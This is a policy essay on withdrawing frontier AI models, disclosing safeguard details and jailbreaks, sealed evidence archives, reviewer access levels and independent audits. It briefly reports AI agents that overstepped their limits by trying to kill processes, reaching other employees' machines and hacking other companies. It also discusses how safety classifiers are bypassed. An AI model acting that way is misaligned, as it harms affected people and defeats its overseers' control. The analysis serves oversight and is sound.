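To justify restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

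This is reasonable evidence for a return to limited use by the company's own staff, but it would be weak evidence for a wider release. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The replays also covered failures that OpenAI already knew about, while the original problem was of a kind that nobody had anticipated.

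A developer that grades failures by their outcome will underestimate the severity of those that happened to end well. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to connect to machines belonging to other employees.

The user also has the final say and can resume a paused session if they judge the alarm to be false. Because the user wants the task finished, adding a second reviewer for serious alerts would be useful.

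### The cost to people who depend on the model

Withdrawal also harms legitimate users, as the temporary suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. A company may have spent weeks adapting its product to one version, and the restored version may respond differently. Customers who fine-tuned the withdrawn version can lose that work. Security teams lose a tool for finding flaws, while attackers can use an open model instead.

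After a partial withdrawal, people must take over some of the component's work. In one of Malomgré and Simoens's demonstrations, an assistant drafts replies to patient messages. At first, the safeguard referred 9 of 15 drafts to staff because its uncertainty was too high to allow or block them. After two updates, it referred none, allowing nine and blocking six. The messages were invented, but at the initial rate a hospital with 1,000 messages a day would have to review 600 drafts by hand. It would need to know whether it has enough staff for this before relying on such a fallback.

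Developers can limit the disruption from revoking access by doing it as narrowly as the problem allows, starting with one account or one tool, and by keeping the previous version ready to run. They can also tell customers before launch what would trigger a withdrawal and which version would replace the current one, so that customers with critical uses can test the replacement in advance.

Dependence can also delay a rollback, because the person in charge has more reason to wait for certainty as more customers rely on the model. Agreeing on a trigger before launch helps because nobody then has to weigh lost business against safety during an incident.

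### Who can compel withdrawal

A developer can withdraw its own model, and a cloud company's contract with the developer may allow it to stop hosting the model. In the European Union, the European Commission can also demand withdrawal. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

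*Article 93* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict a model's market availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex, gives providers procedural rights from the EU's market surveillance rules.

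The Commission has begun to use its investigative powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain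 under human direction’* (2026). No withdrawal order appears to have followed so far.

Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed, because they happened during testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, believe the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Even if the Commission is right, an order to reduce the risk would suit a model used only internally better than withdrawal would, because there is no product on the market to withdraw.

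The Commission also has limited capacity. Its AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Access to the models can depend on other governments. According to The New Indian Express, the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

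Legal withdrawal is therefore too slow to replace a developer's own rollback. Even a two-week procedure would add 6,720 events at the constant rate in the earlier example. Legal withdrawal is mainly useful against a provider that refuses to act, and it works best on hosted models, which the provider can close to European users. A provider of open weights could obey an order to stop distributing the files, but it could not carry out a recall.

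## How much of a safeguard to disclose

Once a developer publishes information about a safeguard, it can't recall it, just as it can't recall published weights. Before releasing a classifier, its test questions or a report on its weaknesses, the developer therefore has to weigh what outsiders could check against what attackers could learn.

### Which parts can be open

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak and are hard to replace, whereas a new key takes seconds to generate. An open design also lets outside experts find mistakes that its designers missed.

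A safety classifier's weights determine every verdict, so someone with a copy can test attacks offline, without the account limits that slow repeated attempts on a hosted service. Unlike an encryption system, a classifier has no separate key that can stay secret when the rest is published.

One compromise is to publish how a filter works but withhold its rules. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a filter that checks a model's answer as it streams to the user in chunks and holds back any chunk that would complete a forbidden pattern. Frost published the method, a proof that it works as specified, and a substitute set of rules for testing. In about 200,000 test cases, half with the real rules and half with the substitute, the filter always made the same decision as a reference version that rescanned the whole answer each time. Outsiders can therefore check the method,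 but these tests don't measure whether the real rules catch harmful text. Frost doesn't claim that the rules would still work if attackers knew them. The rules serve as a secret key, but a poor one, because the developer can't replace them with random new ones.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier released in October 2025, classifies content according to a written policy that the deployer supplies. A small developer can use it without collecting training data and can keep its policy private. Public classifiers also help researchers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, for example, used them to build the simulated filters for their planted-fault tests.

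Neither benefit is evidence that an open classifier resists an attacker who has practised on a copy. A developer could measure how much a copy helps by giving one team the classifier and an equally skilled team only hosted access, then comparing how often each gets past the hosted service. A small difference would support publishing the weights. If the difference is large, the developer can still publish the classifier for others to use, but should protect its own service with a different one.

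Whether to publish a threshold depends on what it measures. A classifier's cut-off is the score above which it blocks a request. Publishing the exact figure mainly helps people who want to stay just below it, and outsiders can judge the classifier from its error rates. A danger threshold, such as the level of biological skill at which a developer would withhold a model, is of little use to an attacker, but reviewers need it to judge whether a test result was good enough. METR had to review the gpt-oss study without OpenAI's internal thresholds.

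Developers can usually publish the categories they block. Anthropic lists dozens of activities that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block or allow, without giving cut-off scores. An attacker gains little from learning that the classifiers should block ransomware. But security professionals learn which work the service will refuse, and testers learn which results count as a bypass. The list needs a date, since Anthropic may change the classifiers.

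Test questions are harder to publish because they can leak into training data, and outsiders often can't tell when they have. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately reported the overlap between its training and test data.

Encrypting a benchmark reduces accidental leaks by keeping readable copies off the web. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), the agent benchmark AppWorld distributes its tasks and scoring software in encrypted form and requires anyone who republishes them to do the same. But encryption doesn't stop a developer who can decrypt the tasks from training on them. A better check is to publish some questions and withhold others of equal difficulty. If a model scores 90% on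 the published questions and 70% on the withheld ones, it has probably trained on the published set.

### Matching a safety claim to its evidence

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed disclosure rules for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that outsiders are often least able to check the most consequential safety claims. Their rules would cover papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. Reporting a benchmark score would not bring a paper under the rules unless the paper used the score to support such a claim.

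Each paper would include a claim inventory. For every safety claim, the researchers would state its scope, the materials needed to check it, and any uncertainty caused by limited access. They would also assign the claim to one of three disclosure tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the researchers provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise the risk of harm | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, the model version and instructions for repeating the test | A full empirical conclusion |
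| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The materials to approved reviewers, and a summary with reasons for redactions to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Claim-restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons why nobody outside can check it | Background only |

A scope statement would specify which version of the model the researchers tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which other parts of the system were present, and what remains uncertain. A reader could then see, for example, that a result came from a model with its safeguards switched off and doesn't describe the public service.

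NeurIPS would introduce the rules in three phases. In the first year, it would add five questions to its checklist, and ordinary reviewers would check the inventories. In the second, a confidential panel would examine the restricted evidence for at most five papers. Disclosure labels and sanctions would follow in the third. Researchers who justified their tier poorly would have to revise their paper. If they refused to move to a more open tier, the conference would weaken the claim in its final assessment and label it as restricted. If researchers requested confidentiality in bad faith, the conference would reject their paper.

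Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented paper claiming that a model stays below a danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel receives all 2,400 test prompts, the scores and the reasoning behind the threshold, while the public gets a summary. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but notes that the researchers didn't test the model as an agent or check whether detecting the test changed its behaviour. The software that scored the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200.

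If that rate held for the whole test, about 192 of the 2,400 scores would be in doubt. Whether this matters depends on how far below the threshold the model scored, which the sample summary omits. A developer using this format should publish that margin, since it reveals nothing about the prompts.

If nobody outside can review the evidence for a claim, the claim may stay in the paper, but it can't support a conclusion that the model is below a threshold or ready for release. In the same example, the researchers also report 90 days of monitoring without a serious incident, but they can't share the records, so this counts only as background. By the same rule, a developer making access decisions may keep evidence secret but may not count it as a reason to widen access.

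The rule could block a safe release, because the most dangerous tests may produce the evidence that is hardest to share. A developer can often avoid this by finding a government reviewer with the right clearance, which moves the claim into the controlled tier. If no such reviewer exists, delay is the safer choice. The rule shouldn't apply equally to narrowing access, because unreviewed evidence of danger can justify a temporary restriction while someone checks it.

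NeurIPS has no authority over releases, and developers can announce safety results in their own documents. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect developers to accept the rules because they value peer review, but one facing an inconvenient review could avoid the conference. The proposal is more useful as a template that developers and regulators could adopt.

### A public summary and a sealed archive

A developer can use the controlled tier for its own release decisions by splitting the evidence into a public summary and a restricted archive. The summary contains the claim, its scope, the method, the error rates and the known weaknesses. The archive contains the prompts, answers, scores and logs. A reviewer who opens the archive months later needs to know that the developer hasn't changed it since publishing the summary.

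A cryptographic hash makes this possible. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. The procedure is simple:

1. The developer completes the archive, computes its hash and publishes the hash with the summary.
2. The reviewer receives the archive and computes its hash independently.
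3. If the two hashes match, the archive is the one to which the developer committed.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company uses the hash function SHA-3-512 in this way for software flaws found by its Claude models. Altering a given file without changing its hash would take about 2^512 attempts. A developer preparing two different files with the same hash in advance would need about 2^256 attempts, still far more than any computer could make.

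The hash doesn't reveal a long archive, but it can give away a short file. If the file contained only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Until the company notifies the software's maintainers, an entry contains only a date and a hash of the record. Anthropic adds a severity rating once it has sent the report, then adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then download the record and check it against the original hash. Anthropic keeps the hashes of withdrawn entries, so outsiders can see that an entry existed.

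According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a matching hash proves only that the file existed when the developer committed to it and hasn't changed since. The contents could still be wrong or incomplete. A developer could also run ten tests, seal the results of each and open only the best. To prevent this, the developer should commit to the test plan before starting and publish every hash, so that a reviewer can ask about the results that remain sealed.

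The date also needs independent proof. Anthropic takes the commitment dates in its ledger from its own records and acknowledges that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A developer can get stronger evidence by recording the hash with an outside timestamping service, such as OpenTimestamps, which links it to a public blockchain.

The public can check some evidence even when the test itself is protected. The public archive for the study of loopholes in AppWorld omits the benchmark's protected tasks but includes a program that recalculates the reported counts from the recorded results. Readers can therefore check the arithmetic, but only someone with access to the tasks can judge whether the recorded results are right.

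### Reporting a jailbreak

Many people who find a jailbreak have no good way to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete reporting routes. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they had such programmes at all. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, they could flag an answer but could not describe the technique behind it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

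Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Researchers face legal uncertainty too. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites jailbreak reports by email but excludes adversarial testing of the company's models, so a person who reports a jailbreak can't be sure of legal protection.

Official programmes can create a different problem by restricting what participants may disclose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of the company's biological safeguards. Accepted participants receive the test questions and must sign a confidentiality agreement. They may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it, and the published terms set no end date for this restriction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave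 describe similarly broad terms at OpenAI and add that it is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has looser terms. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, although Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after Fable 5's suspension. Another reason may be that biological information is more dangerous to publish, but that would only justify withholding the harmful answers, not the fact that a safeguard failed and was later repaired. Confidentiality terms can also change during a programme. Tech Brew reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had loosened its agreements with partners using its Mythos model to find software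 flaws, so they could share important findings more widely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover complete prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Each developer would accept reports all year and publish the criteria it uses to grade them, and an independent expert would hear appeals.

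In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers at once, set a limited embargo and publish figures on how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI into that centre's process, but developers still have to choose to respond. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could gain work from a clearinghouse, but Anthropic's published terms support the complaint about permanent confidentiality.

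### When a restricted report should become public

Software security provides a starting point. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic aims to share details of a flaw after 90 days or when a fix is available, whichever comes first. For critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting, it aims for a fix within seven days. It generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so users have time to install the fix.

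The security company VulnCheck argued in June 2026 that parts of this policy appear to contradict each other. The timings are consistent if Anthropic intends to publish basic details when the repair is made and the rest 45 days later, but Anthropic should say so clearly. Because the ledger of commitments is public, VulnCheck could also check whether Anthropic was keeping to its own timetable, and it identified ten findings that remained sealed after their 90-day deadline.

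Deadlines will often pass before anyone repairs the flaw. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of repairs for 629, about 12%, although some of the reports were recent.

Jailbreaks need a different timetable. A host can repair its service for every user at once, so it has little need for a 45-day installation period. But it is harder to be sure that the repair works, because a classifier trained to stop one technique may miss a close variant. The same technique may also work on another company's model, or on downloaded copies that nobody can repair centrally. Before publishing how a jailbreak works, the developer or clearinghouse should have evidence of four things:

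- Someone who didn't build the repair has tried the original technique and close variants on every route to the model, and none works reliably.
- Other developers have tested the technique on their models and have either repaired them or had the agreed time to do so.
- The technique doesn't unlock seriously harmful help from widely downloaded models beyond what people can already get from other tools.
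- The report contains enough detail for defenders to learn from it, without the harmful answers or complete working prompts.

If the deadline passes without a repair, the jailbreak's existence and severity should still become public, along with the affected product and the date of the report. The method should go to a government body or a clearinghouse instead. Publishing the method of a software attack can help users protect themselves, but people who use a hosted chatbot can't repair its safeguards.

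Once a technique is circulating widely, restricting the report mostly harms defenders who haven't seen it. Anthropic's software policy allows earlier publication when details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack in progress. The same exception makes sense for jailbreaks, though the harmful answers they elicit should remain restricted.

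## Independent review of the evidence

Developers gain commercially from opening their models to more people, so their own evidence that a safeguard works needs an outside check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to keep a launch on schedule. An outside review can counter this pressure only if the developer doesn't control it.

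### What makes a review independent

The independence of a review depends on who pays for it, who selects the reviewer, who sets the scope, who may publish the findings, and whether a negative finding can stop the change of tier.

A reviewer's fee should not depend on the result. Even with a fixed fee, the reviewer may expect a favourable report to bring more work. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients rubber-stamped those clients' accounts. Insurers could pay the reviewer instead, or a regulator could, from a common fund or an industry levy. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The proposal leaves the choice open because there is little evidence on how well these options work.

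A developer that selects its own reviewer can look for a lenient one, and the reviewer knows that access to the next model depends on good relations with the developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient reviewer. A government body such as CAISI, which reviewed Fable 5's safeguards, doesn't need the developer's fees, but it may still need the developer's cooperation.

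Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find a problem. Without that freedom, a reviewer can do competent work and still leave the main question unanswered. For example, METR reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study but not the decision to release the weights.

Developers have good reasons to remove some details, such as working attack methods, from a published review, but they shouldn't be able to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Readers can't see what is missing, so the reviewer needs the right to tell them that the developer removed something and how this affects the conclusions.

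The power to stop a change of tier is the hardest to grant a reviewer. Without it, a reviewer can only persuade the developer or publish a disagreement. A developer could grant a limited form of this power by committing in advance not to change the tier until the reviewer confirms a specific claim, for example that the classifier runs on every route to the model. This is more practical than a general veto, which would make the reviewer partly responsible for a business decision.

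### How much access a reviewer needs

An independent reviewer also needs enough access to find problems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and the time available for evaluation.

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, a reviewer can send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives a full view of those workings and more control over training. Information access covers training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations, and its safeguards.

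The time outside evaluators need is easy to overlook. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed.

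The taxonomy combines these dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests to several versions, including one without refusal training, with filters on or off | System prompt, list of safeguards, design and error rates of filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the reviewer's data, probabilities of possible outputs, classifier verdicts | Detailed evaluation methods, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
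| AL3 | Full view of internal activity, custom training objectives, direct access to classifiers | Full internal reports, filter thresholds, detailed contents of training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for developers. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also match the levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

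The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, but they also indicate which claims about safeguards a reviewer could check. The column on faults is inferred, because the taxonomy doesn't cover fault testing.

| Level | Resistance to bypass | Resistance to removal | Safe behaviour under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Yes, for obvious weaknesses | Only what the model can do without refusals, not how hard they are to remove | No; the reviewer can switch filters off but can't make them fail |
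| AL2 | Yes, including whether several layers miss the same requests | Yes, for the types of fine-tuning the developer allows | Only partly; missing verdicts may be visible if they happen to occur |
| AL3 | Yes, with attacks that use the model's internal workings | Yes, with a much wider range of training methods | Only partly; the reviewer can test a classifier alone but not the service around it |

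Switching off a classifier at AL1 may not show how the service behaves under faults, because the service may handle a planned shutdown differently from a verdict that never arrives. To test this, the reviewer needs permission to inject faults into a realistic copy of the service. This would reveal few trade secrets, because the reviewer wouldn't need to see the weights.

More access of one kind doesn't fully make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues note that a reviewer with black-box access will struggle to find a hidden backdoor even after reading the full training data. Reviewers also need more time if the developer changes a safeguard during the review, as OpenAI did after UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5.

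The usual argument against AL3 is that a reviewer who sees the model's internal workings may be able to reconstruct parts of it. This argument is much weaker when the developer plans to publish the weights, because everyone will soon have the same access. Such a developer should give the reviewer white-box access before the release, while a negative finding can still prevent it.

### What an audit would let outsiders conclude

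Reviewers with access to only one model can't tell whether the company runs a less protected version elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. Because the audit covers the whole company, auditors might find that the main product is well protected but a customer's special version lacks the same filters, or that a system has changed since its last test.

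The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an outsider can be in the auditor's conclusions. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | The company's account of its practices, or dangerous abilities that only better tests would reveal |
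| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced some of the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Systems the auditor didn't sample, or long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and the auditor would have found most corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
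| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is complying even if it has strong reasons to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

The most important difference for a change of tier is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's statements, while at AAL-2 the auditor checks that the tested system is the one in use and can detect whether the company reported only its favourable results. A sealed archive of the kind used for restricted evidence would help the auditor detect such selective reporting. AAL-1 may be enough for a modest increase in the number of vetted users, but a public launch of a model with dangerous capabilities calls for AAL-2.

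Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The levels describe an auditor's methods and access but not their skill, which audits with deliberately planted flaws could help measure.

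An audit's conclusions can quickly become outdated. Under the proposal, a certificate would state the model version, safety settings and deployment route that the auditor examined, and a material change to any of them would prompt a new review. There is no agreement yet on which changes are material, but moving to a wider tier should count as material.

If a company refuses an auditor access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. This rule makes sense for a developer that wants to widen access to a component, because refusing the auditor then gives the developer no advantage. However, the proposal applies mainly to closed models, and only part of it carries over to open weights.

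### Objections to auditing

Audits are expensive, and a small start-up might abandon a launch because it can't afford one. Brundage and colleagues reply that automation could lower the cost and that developers can use cheaper audits where a mistake would do less harm. Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of $200 million a year. An audit costing $5 million a year would use 2.5% of that.

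Auditors could also leak secrets or use what they learn at one company when they work for another. Proposed remedies include using secure computers, working on the company's premises, and dividing sensitive information among several auditors. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts and records of every file an evaluator opens. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, but more advanced methods, which would let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets, are less mature. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one, but only on small systems outside normal use.

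The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They suggest training academics, accrediting auditors, and letting large professional firms hire specialists for parts of an audit. They think this could supply enough auditors for the lower assurance levels, but not enough to audit every developer at the highest. Some precautions against leaks would worsen the shortage. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that developers and evaluators have discussed barring staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

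A small field with a few large clients is also easy to capture. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence, but a specialist in frontier AI may have too few clients to stay below such a limit. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The proposal is strong in principle, but the body's powers would require new laws. Until then, the main protections are disclosure and pressure from customers, investors and insurers. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

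An independent auditor can't make up for a poor test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who also contributed to the auditing proposal, adds that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. The assurance levels partly address this by requiring auditors to state their assumptions. But an AAL-2 audit of a weak jailbreak test would mainly confirm that the company ran it correctly, so auditors also need the freedom to run a better one.

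### What company frameworks promise

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they identify dangerous capabilities and decide what to do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these documents for the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

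Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research. The table gives the scores most relevant to release decisions and outside review.

| Commitment | Highest score | Other results |
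|---|---|---|
| Clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75%, six companies | Nine of the 12 scored at least 50% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 50%, four companies | The other eight scored 25% or less |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | No company specified one, such as a maximum jailbreak rate |
| Outside verification that these safeguards are sufficient | 25%, OpenAI and G42 | Both companies left the review to their own discretion |
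| Outside repetition of safeguard tests | 50%, Anthropic | Nine scored 10% or less |
| External audit | 90%, G42 | Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50% |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All 12 scored 0% |

Companies scored much higher for having a decision procedure than for letting outsiders check the evidence it relies on. An auditor could confirm that the required executives met and approved a decision without learning whether the safeguard works. In its framework, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

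The zeros for non-interference mean that no framework contained a promise to let evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. They don't show that any company suppressed a finding. Stelling and colleagues scored only the promises in the frameworks, so a company could score low despite good unpublished practices, or high despite ignoring its promises.

The scores also call for some caution because they involve judgement and because SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that scored highest for external audit. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The scores are most useful for finding missing commitments, which readers can check in the documents, and least useful for ranking companies whose scores differ by a few points.

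### What laws and codes require

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to fine a company for skipping an outside review if it had promised only to "consider" one.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and while qualified evaluators are scarce, many signatories could go without external evaluation.

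Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 focus more on the reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.

A yearly audit is too slow to be the only check on a change of tier. Z.ai moved GLM-5.3 from hosted access to open weights in two weeks, so a yearly audit could easily fall long before or after such a change. Brundage and colleagues propose combining regular audits with reviews triggered by a major release or serious incident. A law could likewise require a new review before a developer publishes weights or opens a restricted model to everyone.

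The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that does not impose any regulation. According to NPR, they agreed in it to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI made more specific promises that month. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their company with access comparable to an employee's. Such access could give evaluators much of what AAL-2 and AAL-3 require, including interviews with staff and a view of decisions as the company makes them.

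Both companies have started carrying out their pledges. Anthropic first chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. By mid-October, it had also given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to comments from security specialists in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI systems. None of the embedded teams appears to have published a report yet.

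OpenAI seems to be offering evaluators less access than it promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they won't have the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI's own description supports this criticism, since it offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

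Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty has a different weakness. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. METR's involvement is therefore valuable as a second opinion. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

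The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' unnamed sources, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, though some of Anthropic's talks had changed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

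Apollo's published terms with OpenAI are more precise. Its team of six will work at the company for four months and produce two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence behind them, so readers may have to take some findings on trust.

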